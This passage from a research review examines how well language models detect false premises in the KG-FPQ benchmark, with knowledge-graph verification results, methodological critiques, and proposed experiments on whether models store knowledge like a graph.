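4. If it decides that the premise is false, the program adds a note to the question saying so, and the model then answers.

GPT-4o-mini flagged 44% of the false premises without any facts from the graph, and 94% with the logical statements and the best of three search methods. It flagged 60% and 9% with the other two methods, so looking up facts can also make a model worse at spotting false premises.

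The best method also depended on the model. A simple search reduced Llama-3.1-8B's false alarms on true premises from 80% to 13%, and the model still flagged 80% of the false premises. The search method that worked best for GPT-4o-mini reduced Llama's false alarms only to 60%.

Verification had a smaller effect on the final answers, raising accuracy by 1 to 9 percentage points across six models. GPT-4o-mini improved most, from 83.8% to 92.4%, but a general warning that the question might contain a false premise also brought it to 92.4%. If the test kept KG-FPQ's ratio of six false premises to each true one, a model that always answered "no" would score 85.7%, so a higher score could partly come from answering "no" more often. In the appendix's results, two of the six models did slightly worse on true premises and the other four did slightly better.

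Qin and colleagues compare questions by number of hops but don't report results by confusability level. For multi-hop questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at detecting false premises rose from 68.7% without facts to 95.2% with the best search method. The improvement was smaller for single-hop questions, which should include the closest substitutes. But true premises are also single links in the graph, so the single-hop group may contain them. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether verification helps less with the most confusable premises.

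One of the paper's examples shows a weakness in the method. The question is whether *The Dark Knight* received an award at the 16th Screen Actors Guild Awards, and the search returns the fact that it received one at the 81st Academy Awards. The method correctly flags the premise as false, but the retrieved fact doesn't justify that label, because a film can win awards at both ceremonies. By the same reasoning, the method would reject a true premise whenever the search returned a different award.

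The method also seems to look up its facts in the same graph that Zhu and colleagues used to build the questions. If a true fact is missing from that graph, as Hitchcock's appearance in *Psycho* might be, the benchmark could label it false and the method could wrongly reject it, which would be scored as correct. Checking the answers against an independent source would avoid this. The results show that a relevant fact can help a model reject a premise, but not how well the method would work on questions from real users.

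### Do models store knowledge like a graph?

Zhu and colleagues suggest that language models may store knowledge in a structure similar to a graph, which would explain why a substitute near the subject misleads models more often than a distant one. This remains a conjecture, because the same pattern could arise from how often names appear together in training text. Liverpool is one link from Lennon in the graph, but writers also often mention the two together, so a model could associate them without storing a graph-like structure.

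Researchers could test the conjecture on a model whose training text is public. They could count how often each substitute appears near the subject in that text, then compare substitutes with similar counts but different numbers of hops. If acceptance still fell as the number of hops increased, joint mentions would not explain the effect.

An experiment with invented facts would give stronger evidence. Researchers could train a small model on text saying that Ana married Ben and that Ben comes from the town of Tarvo, without mentioning Ana and Tarvo together. The text would also mention a second town just as often, but with no connection to Ana. After teaching the model where Ana died, the researchers would ask it questions that falsely assume she died in one town or the other. If the model accepted the premise more often for Tarvo, and the difference disappeared in a model trained without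 the sentence about the marriage, the indirect link through Ben would be the likely cause.
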